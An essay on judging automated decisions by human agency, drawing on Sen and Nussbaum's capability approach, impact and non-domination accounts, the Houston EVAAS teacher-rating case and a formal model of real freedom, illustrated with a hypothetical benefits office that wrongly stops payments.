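# Human agency as a capacity, and how to judge automated decisions by it

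## What it means to treat human agency as a capacity

Human agency is a person's ability to form aims and act on them with effect. Philosophers since Aristotle have studied it, largely to explain how what people do differs from what merely happens to them. Some ethicists of technology also use it as a standard, judging a technology by whether people keep the ability to understand it, contest its decisions and steer how it works. Such a view is capacity-based, meaning that it defines agency by the powers a person has, whether or not she is using them. Philosophers dispute whether agency should be defined this way.

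The standard draws on the philosophy of action, which concerns what it takes to act at all, and on the capability approach, which judges how people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach. The approach grew out of arguments about poverty and inequality, and ethicists applied it to software only later.

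### Automated decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person, the decision subject, that software makes or largely determines. The definition includes "largely" because a human often gives the final approval. Some judges, for example, use software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. *A matter of choice*, the 2025 Human Development Report from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), notes that this software only recommends, and that how much it really decides depends on how strongly law, custom or convenience pushes judges to follow it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is narrower. As summarized in Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Agency*, it gives people a right against decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision might fall outside that category if an official confirms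 every output without looking, even though software largely determined it.

The simplest software follows a fixed rule that somebody wrote, such as stopping a payment if recorded monthly income exceeds the limit. Anyone with the rule and the record can work out the result by hand. Other software uses a learned score, where a program derives the rule from past cases instead of a person writing it. For example, it might use several years of claims, marked to show which turned out to be overpayments, to give each new claim a number. Officials then choose the cut-off that turns this number into a decision.

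A language-model agent goes further because it can carry out a task with little supervision. It is built on a large language model, a system that developers train on very large amounts of human text. Such an agent could read a claimant's file, write to her employer for a payslip, assess the reply, stop the payment and draft the letter informing her. UNDP contrasts ordinary digital tools, which behave consistently and stay the same until someone updates them, with AI agents, which are often unpredictable, hard to interpret and liable to change over time. It treats these as the ends of a spectrum, which seems right, since even a fixed rule is opaque if the office keeps it secret.

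A hypothetical city benefits office scores every claim with a learned model and stops the payment when the score passes a cut-off. It stops 5,000 payments a year this way. In 4,000 of those cases the claimant no longer qualifies, but in the other 1,000 the claimant still does, and the office is wrong to stop paying. One of the 1,000 is a woman whose employer reported the same month's wages twice, so her recorded earnings are too high for her to qualify. She gets a letter saying that her payment has stopped and that she has a right to appeal.

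It is useful to know that one stop in five is a mistake, but that figure doesn't measure the agency of the people affected. Two offices could each wrongly stop 1,000 payments, but in one, nearly everyone affected could find the mistake and have it reversed within a week, while in the other hardly anyone could.

### A power, its use, and a right to it

Having a right to do something, being able to do it and doing it are different things, though they are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with voting. A woman may have the legal right to vote, and nobody would stop her, but she has no way to reach the nearest polling station, which is 200 kilometres away. Another woman lives close to a polling station, but the law bars women from voting, or she risks violence if she tries. Someone else could vote without difficulty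 but decides to stay at home.

None of these people votes, so they all count the same in a turnout figure. Only the one who stayed at home by choice had the power to vote. A capacity-based account is about that power, so under it a person is not at fault for leaving the power unused, and a government deserves no credit merely for putting the right in a statute.

### The standard account of agency

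Philosophers of action define this capacity more exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and "agency" as the exercise of that capacity. (UNDP and the Rutgers lab, like most people who apply the idea to technology, use the word for the capacity itself.) On the standard account, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), the capacity to act is the capacity to act intentionally, and other actions derive from intentional ones. For example, if you intentionally turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting the burglar is unintentional but still counts as something you did, because you did it by doing something intentional.

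Anscombe and Davidson also tied intentional action to reasons. A person acts for a reason when two premises, her goal and her view of how to reach it, make sense of what she does. Davidson added a causal theory, on which an event is an intentional action if the agent's desires and beliefs cause it in the right way. Some philosophers hold instead that people can start an action spontaneously, for no reason. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinctive because they care which of their own desires move them. Others point to simple organisms that seem to act without beliefs or desires. These disagreements matter little for judging a benefits office.

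The two premises are more useful. The woman with the duplicated wages has a goal, getting her payment back, but if the letter contains only the phrase "change of circumstances", she cannot supply the second premise. She can telephone, plead, or post every document she owns, but she cannot intentionally correct the double entry because she does not know it exists. If a clerk happens to notice the duplicate in her payslips, she has corrected the record unintentionally, in roughly the way the householder alerted the burglar.

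However, this account is not enough on its own to judge technology. The claimant can act intentionally whatever the benefits office does to her, as can a prisoner in a cell, so by this standard a well-run office and a terrible one are equal. Philosophers developed the theory to explain intentional action itself, so this is not a flaw in it, but distinguishing the two offices requires an account of what people can bring about in their circumstances.

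### The capability approach

Sen proposed measuring advantage by what people are able to do and be. Some economists measured it by resources, such as income, and others by satisfaction, and Sen objected to both. In a 1979 lecture, Sen compared two people who have the same resources, one of whom has a disability. She can do less with the same money, and she also has to spend more of it, on a wheelchair for example, before she can start on anything else. Satisfaction can mislead because people who live in deprivation often lower their expectations in order to cope. If they tell a survey that they are satisfied, it may be only because they have learned to expect less.

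The vocabulary is simple enough. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, being housed or taking part in politics. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning that the person has reason to value. (Some theorists drop the last condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and count the ability to pollute or to kill as a capability too. The point has some bite here, since knowing what raises a score helps an honest claimant to fix her record and a dishonest one to disguise hers.)

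Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, explain the difference with a standard example. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, so their functioning is the same. But the person who is fasting is free to eat, which makes her situation very different, and a measure of functionings alone would miss that freedom.

The benefits office likewise cannot tell from a low number of appeals whether claimants are satisfied or helpless. A claimant who does not appeal because she has found a better job and no longer cares looks the same in the register as one who does not appeal because she cannot understand the letter. Requiring everyone to appeal would not help either. Sen and Nussbaum prefer capabilities to functionings partly to avoid that kind of paternalism, because people should have the option and some will reasonably choose not to use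 it.

A resource becomes a capability under conditions that Sen called conversion factors. The usual example is a bicycle. Whether owning one lets a person get around depends on personal factors, such as her physical condition and whether anyone taught her to ride; on social factors, such as whether local custom allows women to cycle; and on the environment. Ratti and Graves observe that a bicycle greatly expands what its owner can do in the Netherlands but does very little for her in a desert.

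Nussbaum makes a related distinction between internal and combined capabilities. Internal capabilities are a person's own trained or developed abilities. A combined capability is those abilities together with the political, social and economic conditions needed to use them. A fit, practised cyclist in the desert has the internal capability to cycle but lacks the combined one.

Sen seems to have had tangible goods such as bicycles in mind when he wrote about conversion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also counts legal entitlements among the means to well-being. A right of appeal is one such entitlement, and a claimant needs several things to use it. She has to be able to read the office's language and be well enough to gather the papers. Her employer has to be willing to admit a payroll error, and the appeals staff have to be willing to believe a payslip over a database.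 She needs an internet connection if the form exists only online, and transport if the hearing is across town. If any one of these is missing, she may be unable to appeal even though she has the right. The right still matters, because without it even a claimant who had everything else could not appeal, just as a woman who lives near the polling station cannot vote if the law forbids it.

It also matters whether she can appeal without giving up other things she needs. Capability theorists ask which sets of functionings a person can achieve together. Their example is a poor single parent who could hold a job or look after her children properly, but not both. Similarly, a claimant who has to miss three shifts to attend a hearing may not be able to appeal and keep her job.

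### From capabilities to understanding, contesting and steering

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen treated well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for justice in dangerous places lowers her own well-being, but she may still value the freedom to do it because the goal is hers.

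Well-being and agency can also change independently in a benefits office. If a nightly check found the duplicated wages and the office repaid the woman before she opened the letter, her well-being would be restored, but she would have gained no agency. She would be as helpless as before if the check missed the next error. Another claimant might spend months fighting a stop that cost her very little, because she thinks the rule treats her neighbours unfairly. An assessment based only on well-being would count those months as a loss. The nightly check is plainly a good idea, but fixing errors for people is a separate achievement from enabling them to get errors fixed.

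Nussbaum was more specific than Sen about which capabilities matter. She listed ten central ones and held that a government must secure at least a threshold level of each for every citizen, although Ratti and Graves note that it is unclear where the threshold lies. Two of the ten bear most directly on automated decisions. One is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on how one plans one's own life. The other is control over one's environment, which has a political side (participating effectively in the choices that govern one's life) and a material side (including holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others).

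Practical reason requires understanding, and so does agency on the standard account. The claimant cannot plan for next month's rent if she doesn't know why the payment stopped or whether it will stop again. She also lacks a belief about how to achieve her goal, which she needs in order to act for a reason.

Contesting a decision means challenging it before someone who can change it. This belongs mainly under control over one's environment. The payment is part of the woman's material situation, and if she has no way to get a mistaken decision about it reversed, she has no useful control over that part of her situation, however well she understands the mistake.

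Steering means changing what a system does, either in one case, as when a claimant wins an appeal, or in the rule it applies to everyone, as when claimants get the office to stop counting duplicate wage reports. Changing the rule involves the political side of Nussbaum's item and Sen's point that people pursue aims beyond their own welfare. A claimant can seldom change a rule alone. Some theorists speak of collective capabilities, such as political speech and assembly, which people can hold or realize only with others. Ingrid Robeyns has replied that one can accept how much people depend on groups and still hold that individuals are what ultimately matters morally. Her view seems to fit this case. The claimant may have influence over the cut-off only through a tenants' association, but that influence is still valuable because of what it does for her and people like her.

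The Rutgers lab starts from practical concerns and gives nearly the same list. It defines agency as the capacity to turn autonomous choices into action with real effect, and says this capacity depends on decision rights, usable controls, the ability to get an explanation, and ways to appeal or override an AI system's output.

These three abilities do not follow strictly from Sen's or Nussbaum's work, and neither of them set the abilities out as a test for software. One could argue for a fourth, the ability to refuse automated treatment altogether, which is roughly what the European right protects. In the benefits office, being able to refuse would be of little use if it meant losing the payment, but more useful if the office had to offer a human decision instead.

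### The approach in current policy

The capability approach already has some influence on policy through the United Nations. Nussbaum's *The Central Capabilities*, a chapter of her 2011 book *Creating Capabilities*, connects the name "Human Development Approach" with the UNDP office that produces the annual Human Development Reports. The 2025 report applies the approach to AI. Its definition of human agency covers the values people hold, the goals they set and the commitments they make, whether or not any of these leaves them better off. This is Sen's distinction between agency and well-being. According to its disclaimer, the report's advice does not represent the official position of UNDP or of any member state.

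UNDP's test for handing a decision to a machine is whether doing so expands or contracts people's agency and freedom. That a machine seems able to make the decision is not a sufficient reason to let it. Few people want to pore over raw weather data, so a forecast takes away nothing they care about and helps them decide whether to carry an umbrella or when to plant. UNDP's example at the other extreme is a machine that classifies people as combatants or civilians. Nobody can know which action, perhaps carrying a backpack or leaving the house at night, will get them classified as a combatant, so everyone the machine monitors loses freedom, including people it never singles out.

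The reasoning from the battlefield case also applies to the benefits office. If claimants do not know what raises a score, some will turn down an extra shift or put off moving in with a partner in case it raises theirs. Counting only the 5,000 stopped payments would then understate how many people's choices the model affects.

The phrase "handing over" tends to hide another difference between the two examples. With the forecast, the person who gives up the task is the one who benefits. In the benefits office, the staff give up a decision that was never the claimant's to make. The model might free the staff for more interesting work while leaving claimants less able to get an answer from anyone. So UNDP's test also needs to specify whose agency is at stake, and for an automated decision, the decision subject's agency should come first.

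UNDP follows the test with five recommendations. It advises starting with simpler, more tool-like systems and paying particular attention to systems that decide for large numbers of people. It also advises designers to "automate and change rarely; explain and verify often", so that people have time to question a decision before it takes effect. The benefits office, for example, would send the letter before stopping the payment. UNDP also favours automating tedious choices that express little of anyone's agency. Finally, it sees promise in language models as interfaces, because they can translate text and read it aloud for people who cannot read. This last recommendation is, in effect, about conversion factors. By UNDP's test, using a language model to explain the letter to a claimant in her own language is very different from using the same kind of model to decide her claim unaided.

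UNDP asked people in 21 countries how much freedom of choice and control they felt they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years, as digital technologies including AI became more a part of daily life. In countries with a very high Human Development Index, a combined measure of income, education and health, 45.4 percent reported high control now, but only 32.1 percent expected to have it in five years. In the other countries the two shares were nearly the same. UNDP does not know why, and suggests that greater exposure to AI may be part of the reason. Because the survey measures felt control, Sen's warning about satisfaction applies to it. People who are used to having little say may report that they have plenty, and people with a good deal of real power may be pessimistic about keeping it.

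## Choosing which account of agency to judge by

People can feel more or less in control than they really are, so an assessor of the benefits office needs to know what real control consists of. Philosophers offer at least four answers that bear on automated decisions. Agency might be a set of powers inside a person, such as the power to reason and form intentions. It might be a combined capability, which adds the outside conditions she needs to use those powers. It might be the impact she actually has on what happens. Or it might be autonomy, meaning self-government, together with freedom from other people's unchecked power.

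The choice of account can change the verdict. Suppose the office appoints an experienced and conscientious official to review its software's decisions, and no stop takes effect without her approval. She is a fully capable agent if agency is a matter of inner powers, but if agency is impact and she approves all 5,000 stops unchanged, she has hardly any. Both assessments cover only the reviewer and leave out the woman whose employer reported her wages twice.

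### The case against inner powers

Policies on AI often call for a human "in the loop", someone who supervises the machine and can override it. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act both call for human oversight. The usual justification is that humans can reason, understand context and make value judgements, so their presence should make an automated system safer and more lawful.

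Some philosophers of technology reject the account of agency behind this reasoning, along with any other that defines agents by their internal capacities, regardless of what those agents are doing. They accept that such an account suits human rights. A slave and a feudal lord have the same claim to respect because both have the capacity for agency, and it would be deeply wrong to make that claim depend on how much influence each has. But the critics give three arguments that the same account cannot guide the governance of technology.

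One objection is that many capacities belong to people and machines together. An air-defence operator cannot see a distant missile without radar, and a doctor cannot see a foetus without ultrasound. What they perceive and decide depends on both the person and the machine, so it is a mistake to credit it to the human alone. This is a problem for traceability, one condition of what ethicists call meaningful human control. Traceability requires that investigators can always trace an outcome back to at least one human who designed or operated the system. The critics argue that if the decision emerged from the interaction, it cannot be traced to any individual. They also think "control" is the wrong word because it implies that influence goes only one way, when a machine that shapes what its operator sees also influences her.

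Working with a machine can also weaken the capacities that a human reviewer was meant to contribute. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and deskilling is the loss of a skill through handing the task to a machine. If the reviewer spends years reading scores instead of payslips, she may no longer notice a duplicated wage, and the rule that required her supervision would have contributed to that loss.

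The remaining argument is that people have many capacities besides the admirable ones. The reviewer can weigh evidence, but she can also get tired, worry about her targets or lose concentration. An office that employs her for her judgement therefore has no guarantee that her judgement will decide any particular case. The critics add that more accurate software would not solve this, because the problem is how the person and the machine work together.

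### Agency as impact

The critics propose instead that an agent is anything whose impact people experience and that plays a part in what they decide and do. An asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way is not an agent, because the impact makes no difference to anyone's activities. Nor is an alien hermit who spends a lifetime contemplating on a remote planet, however well the hermit reasons. A die is an agent if somebody rolls it to decide what to wear. An ultrasound machine is an agent when a doctor relies on its images, but not when another doctor ignores the same images and trusts her own judgement.

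Older relational theories also locate agency in the relationships between people and technologies, but many attribute it only to the whole combination. Every combination, however, is part of a larger one. The radar and its operator belong to a military unit, the unit to an army and the army to an alliance. If only the whole could be an agent, it would be hard to hold any individual liable. The impact account therefore allows agents at every level. The radar is an agent because it changes what the operator believes. The operator and the radar together are an agent because they change what the commander believes, and the unit is one because it affects what the enemy does next.

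Impact comes in degrees and occurs through six channels. Four operate while a system is in use: gathering information, evaluating it, setting goals and acting. The other two, design and regulation, affect the system from further away, often years earlier. In the benefits office, employers' wage reports supply the information, the model evaluates it, managers set a goal when they choose the cut-off, and the payment system acts. The company that built the model influences all of this through design, and the legislature does so through regulation, if somebody enforces the rules.

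Goal setting has traditionally been the most powerful of these channels. A commander who orders a soldier to fire has more influence over the result than the soldier does. AI can change which channel matters most. If the officials nominally in charge approve whatever a model flags, the model's evaluation has more influence than their decisions. Comparing the channels this way helps show where a decision is really made, which an organisation chart would not reveal.

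### How far the criticism reaches capabilities

The argument about shared capacities counts against the view that a person arrives at the benefits office with her agency complete. It doesn't count against Sen's or Nussbaum's approach, because combined capabilities already include outside conditions such as tools. Neither approach requires deciding whether the rider or the bicycle does the travelling. If a claimant can find the double entry with a payslip, a copy of her record and a translation app, then she is able to find it, and it makes no difference to her if the app deserves some of the credit. Traceability also matters less to her than to a court, which needs to know who caused the error in order to assign blame. She needs someone who can correct the error, and that person may have had no part in causing it.

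The argument does expose one gap, which is that a list of what the claimant can do today would not show whether someone else can take that capability away. If the app belongs to the benefits office, which can withdraw it at any time, she has the capability only for as long as the office lets her keep it.

The argument about weakened skills seems to depend on the view it attacks, since deskilling counts as a loss only if the skill was worth having. If only impact counted, a reviewer who forgot how to read payslips would merely have passed some of her influence to the model. The critics could reply that they are arguing from their opponents' premises, and that anyone who values human capacities should not support policies that weaken them. This is a fair objection to policies that take an overseer's abilities for granted, but not to valuing those abilities. If anything, it is a reason to keep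 measuring them. The critics also concede that nothing can have an impact it lacks the capacity for, so even on their account capacities matter as conditions of impact.

They are more convincing about the tired reviewer. Capability theory can explain part of her case. Five thousand stops a year is about 20 each working day, so if she spent seven hours a day on nothing else, she would have about 20 minutes for each one. If her managers add the task to her other duties and leave her an hour for it, she has three minutes. That might be too little to check a claim properly, in which case she lacks the combined capability, however able she is. But if she has the full seven hours and approves everything anyway because she is bored, she has the capability and does not use it.

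A claimant is free to leave a power unused, but the reviewer holds her power on behalf of other people, who benefit only if she uses it. The assessor should therefore look at what officials actually do, such as how many of the 1,000 wrong stops the reviewer catches, and at what the people affected are able to do. The critics are right about overseers, but their point does not apply to decision subjects.

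Measuring impact also does not show whose influence ought to count. In the case of the duplicated wages, the employer and the model both had a large impact on the outcome and the claimant had none. The same would be true if she had been committing fraud and the model had caught her. The 4,000 people whose payments the office rightly stopped had no more impact than she did, and few people would say they should have had more. A claimant who bribes an official, by contrast, has a great deal of impact. The account explains how people and machines influence one another, which is one of its aims, but to judge the office, an assessor also needs a principle about what the office owes the people it makes decisions about.

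### What people could reasonably endorse

In *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) offer a principle of this kind, which they call the Reasonable Endorsement Test. They argue that an action is morally permissible only if it is consistent with principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. They draw on Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means and on T. M. Scanlon's view that right conduct follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. They use "reasonable" roughly as John Rawls did, to describe a person who is willing to keep to fair terms of cooperation as long as others do.

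The test does not require anyone's actual consent, and it gives no one a veto. A person could endorse a principle because it fits her own values, or because she can see that it is fair even though it puts her at a disadvantage. A teacher who loses her job for neglecting her students is harmed, but she could hardly object to the principle that schools may dismiss teachers for neglect. The test is meant to establish whether the system wrongs people, and showing that it harms them is not enough to establish that.

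One of their main examples is EVAAS, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, which the software company SAS built and the Houston school district used to rate teachers. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the software compared the test score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the result to give the teacher one of five ratings. A result between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from average, and anything under −2 meant "well below". An expert for the teachers pointed out that −1.99 and −2.01 get different ratings although the difference between them is meaningless. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it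 rated ineffective. It did not come close over the next few years, but it still "exited" between a fifth and a quarter of those teachers each year.

Teachers had no way to check their scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher would. Even finding an error would not have helped much. The district explained that correcting one teacher's information would mean paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change every other teacher's report. The judge called this "house-of-cards fragility", because a teacher could be sure of her own score only if everyone else's was also right.

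Rubel and colleagues use four factors to decide whether people could reasonably endorse a system: how reliable it is, whether it judges them on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it puts an unjustified extra burden on some people. The factors interact. Teachers might accept a rather unreliable score as private feedback but not as grounds for dismissal. A perfectly reliable measure of what students learned would still be unfair to a teacher whose class did badly because the room had no air conditioning.

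On their analysis, EVAAS does badly on all four. A teacher could lose her job because of it, and a typing error or a bug that she had no part in could lower her score. On burden, they cite journalists' analysis of Ohio's EVAAS results for 2011–12, in which two-thirds of low-poverty districts had positive scores while two-thirds of high-poverty districts had negative ones.

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The Ohio figures could mean that the method penalizes people who teach poor children, or that poor districts struggle more to hire good teachers, and Rubel and colleagues say only that a complaint about unequal burdens is plausible. The Houston opinion gives no figure for how often EVAAS was wrong, and one of the teachers' own experts agreed that its scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. But the court record shows that nobody in Houston could tell a wrong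 score from a right one. This seems damning enough for a decision about someone's job, because it is hard to see how a teacher could endorse a score as fair when neither she nor her employer can find out whether it is correct.

The moral test is also stricter than the constitutional one. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let only one of the teachers' four claims go forward, that the district had denied them due process by not giving them enough information to challenge a score. It rejected the claim that using EVAAS was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The case never reached trial. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal.

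Claimants at the benefits office could make some of the same complaints. A fifth of the stops are mistakes, a stopped payment may mean missed rent, and the woman with the duplicated wages did nothing to cause the mistake in her case. If duplicates come mainly from agencies that employ casual workers, the people with the least secure jobs also bear most of the errors. But claimants also have an interest in the money going to those who qualify, and a reasonable claimant would accept some mistakes if every alternative led to more.

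But people may be able to endorse a system without having any power over it. An office could be so accurate and considerate that every claimant could reasonably endorse its model, and still give them no way to question what it does. Rubel and colleagues recognize this. They describe their four factors as necessary but not sufficient, and argue elsewhere in the same book that people also have claims to information and to freedom.

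### Autonomy and domination

*Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) combines two views of autonomy that philosophers usually treat as rivals. John Christman's view concerns a person's psychology. She is autonomous if she can form values and act on them, and if she would not feel alienated from those values after reflecting on them over time. Marina Oshana objects that this ignores the person's circumstances. A wife who gladly leaves every important decision to her husband may meet Christman's conditions, but Oshana denies that she is autonomous because she lacks the power to run her own life.

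Oshana's conditions include some financial independence. A person who depends on state support can still be autonomous, but only if the state does not attach improper conditions to that support or end it arbitrarily. On Christman's view, the duplicated wages leave the claimant's autonomy largely intact, since she has the same values as before and can still reflect on them. On Oshana's view, she has less autonomy from the start, because the benefits office can cut off her income by mistake and she has no effective way to stop it.

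Here Oshana follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the ancient Roman idea that being free means not depending on anyone else's will. Pettit began calling this "freedom as non-domination" in 1997. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes a definition of his in which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is therefore still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. However good the master's character, only an outside check would change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes the experience of being dominated as having your welfare depend on other people's decisions when you have "no come-back" against them.

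Pettit also argues against the simpler view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. *Freedom*, a blog post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that this view implies you can make yourself free by ingratiating yourself with whoever might otherwise interfere, which Pettit considers absurd. Suppose a clerk can either restore a claimant's payment or leave her file at the bottom of the pile. If she flatters him for that reason, she is still in his power, even if the flattery works every time.

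Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (2021) that removing domination is not enough for freedom either. They compare two voters. One needs her husband's permission to vote. He gives it and she votes, but she is dominated because he might have refused. The other uses a wheelchair and cannot get up the stairs to the polling station. Like the woman who lives 200 kilometres from hers, this voter has the right to vote but not the power. Pettit's theory explains well what is wrong in the first voter's marriage but is less useful for explaining the problem with the stairs, so Rubel and colleagues hold that freedom requires both non-domination and an adequate degree of autonomy and agency.

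They conclude that the Houston teachers were dominated. If the teachers had understood the system, they could have warned future employers about its scores or campaigned publicly against it. Because they didn't understand it, their only option was to sue, and hardly any teacher could afford to do that alone. This argument is mostly persuasive, although the teachers were not quite helpless. Their union, which had more than 6,100 members, filed the lawsuit in 2014 and won the settlement three years later. This check on the district's power was slow, and it existed only because the teachers had organized.

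The end of the case illustrates Pettit's point. The district dropped its contract with SAS in 2016, before the judge ruled, but it told the court that it was still considering value-added models, including EVAAS, so its teachers were safe only as long as the district chose. After the settlement, the district could no longer dismiss them over unverifiable scores even if it wanted to.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* raises a difficulty for the definition of domination. If the capacity to interfere is enough, domination is almost everywhere, since nearly any stranger in a dark street could rob you. If more is required, the definition risks reducing domination to actual interference. The benefits office is an easier case than the stranger because it has a standing legal power over particular people, who cannot avoid it as they could avoid a stranger by taking another street. The office holds this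 power, not the model, which has no will for anyone to depend on. But the model lets the office use its power on thousands of people with very little effort.

### What each account would reveal about the benefits office

| Account | What the assessor would look for | What the assessor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inner powers | Whether the reviewer and the claimants can reason and form intentions | Nearly everything the office does, since people keep these powers however it treats them |
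| Combined capabilities | Whether a claimant who wants to can find out why her payment stopped and get a mistake reversed, given her language, health, time and money | Whether she can do so only because the office is being kind |
| Impact | Who or what changed the result, and through which channel | Whether those with influence ought to have it, and whether people who had none could have had some |
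| Autonomy and non-domination | Whether claimants could reasonably endorse the model, and whether anyone outside the office can make it correct a mistake | How common each obstacle is in practice, unless the assessor also measures capabilities |

Inner powers are the easiest account to rule out. The other accounts can disagree about the same case. Suppose a kind manager at the office reads every complaint and restores wrongly stopped payments within a week, though no rule requires her to. Claimants have the capability to get errors reversed, and their complaints have a large impact. Only an assessor who asks about domination would notice that claimants would lose both if the manager retired or lost patience.

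Suppose an independent tribunal that can order the office to pay replaces the manager. Its forms come in one language, and a hearing takes fourteen months. The office no longer makes the final decision, so there is less domination, at least formally. An assessor who looked only for outside checks would record an improvement, even though a claimant who cannot read the form, or cannot go fourteen months without the money, is worse off than she was under the manager.

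Combined capabilities are therefore the best starting point, because they distinguish claimants who can get a mistake corrected from those who cannot, and they take practical obstacles into account. To cover what they miss, the assessor should also ask whether the claimant would keep each ability if the office became less friendly. The two ideas are reasonably compatible. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, considers them distinct but more closely connected than an exchange between Pettit and Sen might suggest, and notes that Pettit himself uses the capability approach. The channels of impact are still useful for locating where a claimant would have to intervene. For the woman with the duplicated wages, that place is the wage record, which a reviewer who looks only at the score would miss.

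## Setting the baseline: what people could do before the system and after it

An assessor who thinks a model has reduced claimants' agency is comparing two situations, so she has to describe both. "Claimants have less control now" is too vague to check. A usable statement specifies a person, something she could do before, how much effort or money it took, and what has changed. For example, before the benefits office bought its model, a claimant with a duplicated wage record could correct it by showing a caseworker one payslip, and she lost no money in the meantime. Now she can correct it only by appealing after her payment has stopped.

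### Who could decide what

A system that takes a decision away from one person usually gives it to someone else, so it helps to list everyone involved. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, propose a way to do this for educational software. They treat agency as authority over a particular decision, and ask who can initiate, veto or override it before and after people start using the system. In one of their examples, a learner who is stuck on a problem can ask for a hint, but the tutoring software determines when hints are available and how many attempts she gets. If its designers make hints appear automatically after repeated errors, control shifts towards the software, even though the learner may click and type as much as before.

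Suppose caseworkers handled claims at the benefits office until the office began using the model, and a reviewer now checks each decision to stop payments before it takes effect.

| Party | Before the model | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Could show a caseworker a payslip before he stopped the payment | Learn of a stop from a letter, and can then appeal |
| Caseworkers | Chose which claims to look into and which payments to stop | Answer claimants' calls but cannot restore a payment |
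| Reviewer | The post did not exist | Can veto a stop before it takes effect |
| Managers | Wrote the guidance that caseworkers followed | Choose the cut-off |
| The public | Could read the guidance and lobby the city council to change it | Can lobby the council, but cannot see the cut-off or how the model scores a claim |

The managers have gained the most, because a single number now determines what caseworkers used to decide case by case. The caseworkers have lost the most authority, so an assessor who interviewed only staff might think theirs was the main loss. The public's loss is easy to overlook because no particular person suffers it.

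Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address how power and inequality affect whose agency a system supports. The table has a similar gap, since it shows who holds authority but not how much losing it affects people's lives. For example, a claimant without savings to live on may lose her home while she waits for an appeal.

### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a mathematical model that can describe the difference between what people could do before a system and after it. The model covers anyone the system affects, including people who never use it. One of their examples is a job seeker whose application depends on screening software that she may not know exists.

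The model starts with a person's resources. The list x contains what she has, such as savings and payslips, and X is the set of all the lists she could practically obtain, for instance by buying something or borrowing it from a library. Information counts as a resource, so a letter that explains why a payment stopped adds something to X that a vague letter does not.

Two more symbols stand for what Sen called conversion factors. Her personal characteristics, such as her health and the languages she speaks, are c, and the social conditions she lives in, such as bus routes and social norms, are s. London and Heidari added s to Sen's notation. She can change c and s over the years, by learning a language or campaigning for a bus route, but they are fixed when she makes a choice.

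What she can choose is a list of resources x from X and a pattern of use f from a set F. A pattern of use is a way of using what she has. A payslip can stay in a drawer, for example, or it can go into an envelope with an appeal form. The result is b, a list of everything she would then do and be:

b = f(x; s, c)

In effect, b is a life she could lead. The set of all the lives she can reach is Q:

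Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some f in F and some x in X}

Q describes her position before she chooses, so it is the same whichever life she goes on to pick.

Some of the lives in Q may be wretched. To separate them out, the model uses a function r, which scores each life on basic capabilities such as Nussbaum's ten, and a list of minimum scores, θ. The lives that meet every minimum form a smaller set, Q*, which London and Heidari call the person's real freedom:

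Q* = {b in Q : r(b) ≥ θ}

Here "≥" means at least as high on every score, so a large income cannot make up for having no control over one's environment. The minimums vary only with a person's characteristics, not with her wealth or where she lives. They vary with characteristics because some profound disabilities make certain minimums impossible to reach.

The remaining symbols concern what she wants for herself. The function v scores each life on each of her own goals. These are her considered goals, which may differ from what she happens to feel like doing on a given day. One life beats another if it is at least as good for all of her goals and better for at least one. M, the set of her maximal life plans, contains the lives in Q that no other life in Q beats:

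M = {b in Q : no b′ in Q has v(b′) > v(b)}

Sen's version gave each life a single value. London and Heidari use several scores because some people deny that everything they care about can be measured on one scale. M can therefore contain several very different lives, and it is up to her which to pursue.

An interaction, in this model, is anything another person or an AI system does that changes X, c or s. London and Heidari hold that an interaction is permissible only if it satisfies two conditions. One, which could be called the threshold condition, is that it must not empty Q*. If a prime marks the situation afterwards, then in symbols:

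if Q* ≠ ∅, then Q*′ ≠ ∅

The other, the life-plan condition, is that for every life in M, the interaction must leave her something at least as good by her own standards:

for every b in M, some b′ in Q′ has v(b′) ≥ v(b)

Neither condition forbids an interaction just because it reduces the number of lives open to a person, since she might never have wanted the ones she lost. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a system could satisfy both and still be wrong for some other reason.

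### A claimant's options in numbers

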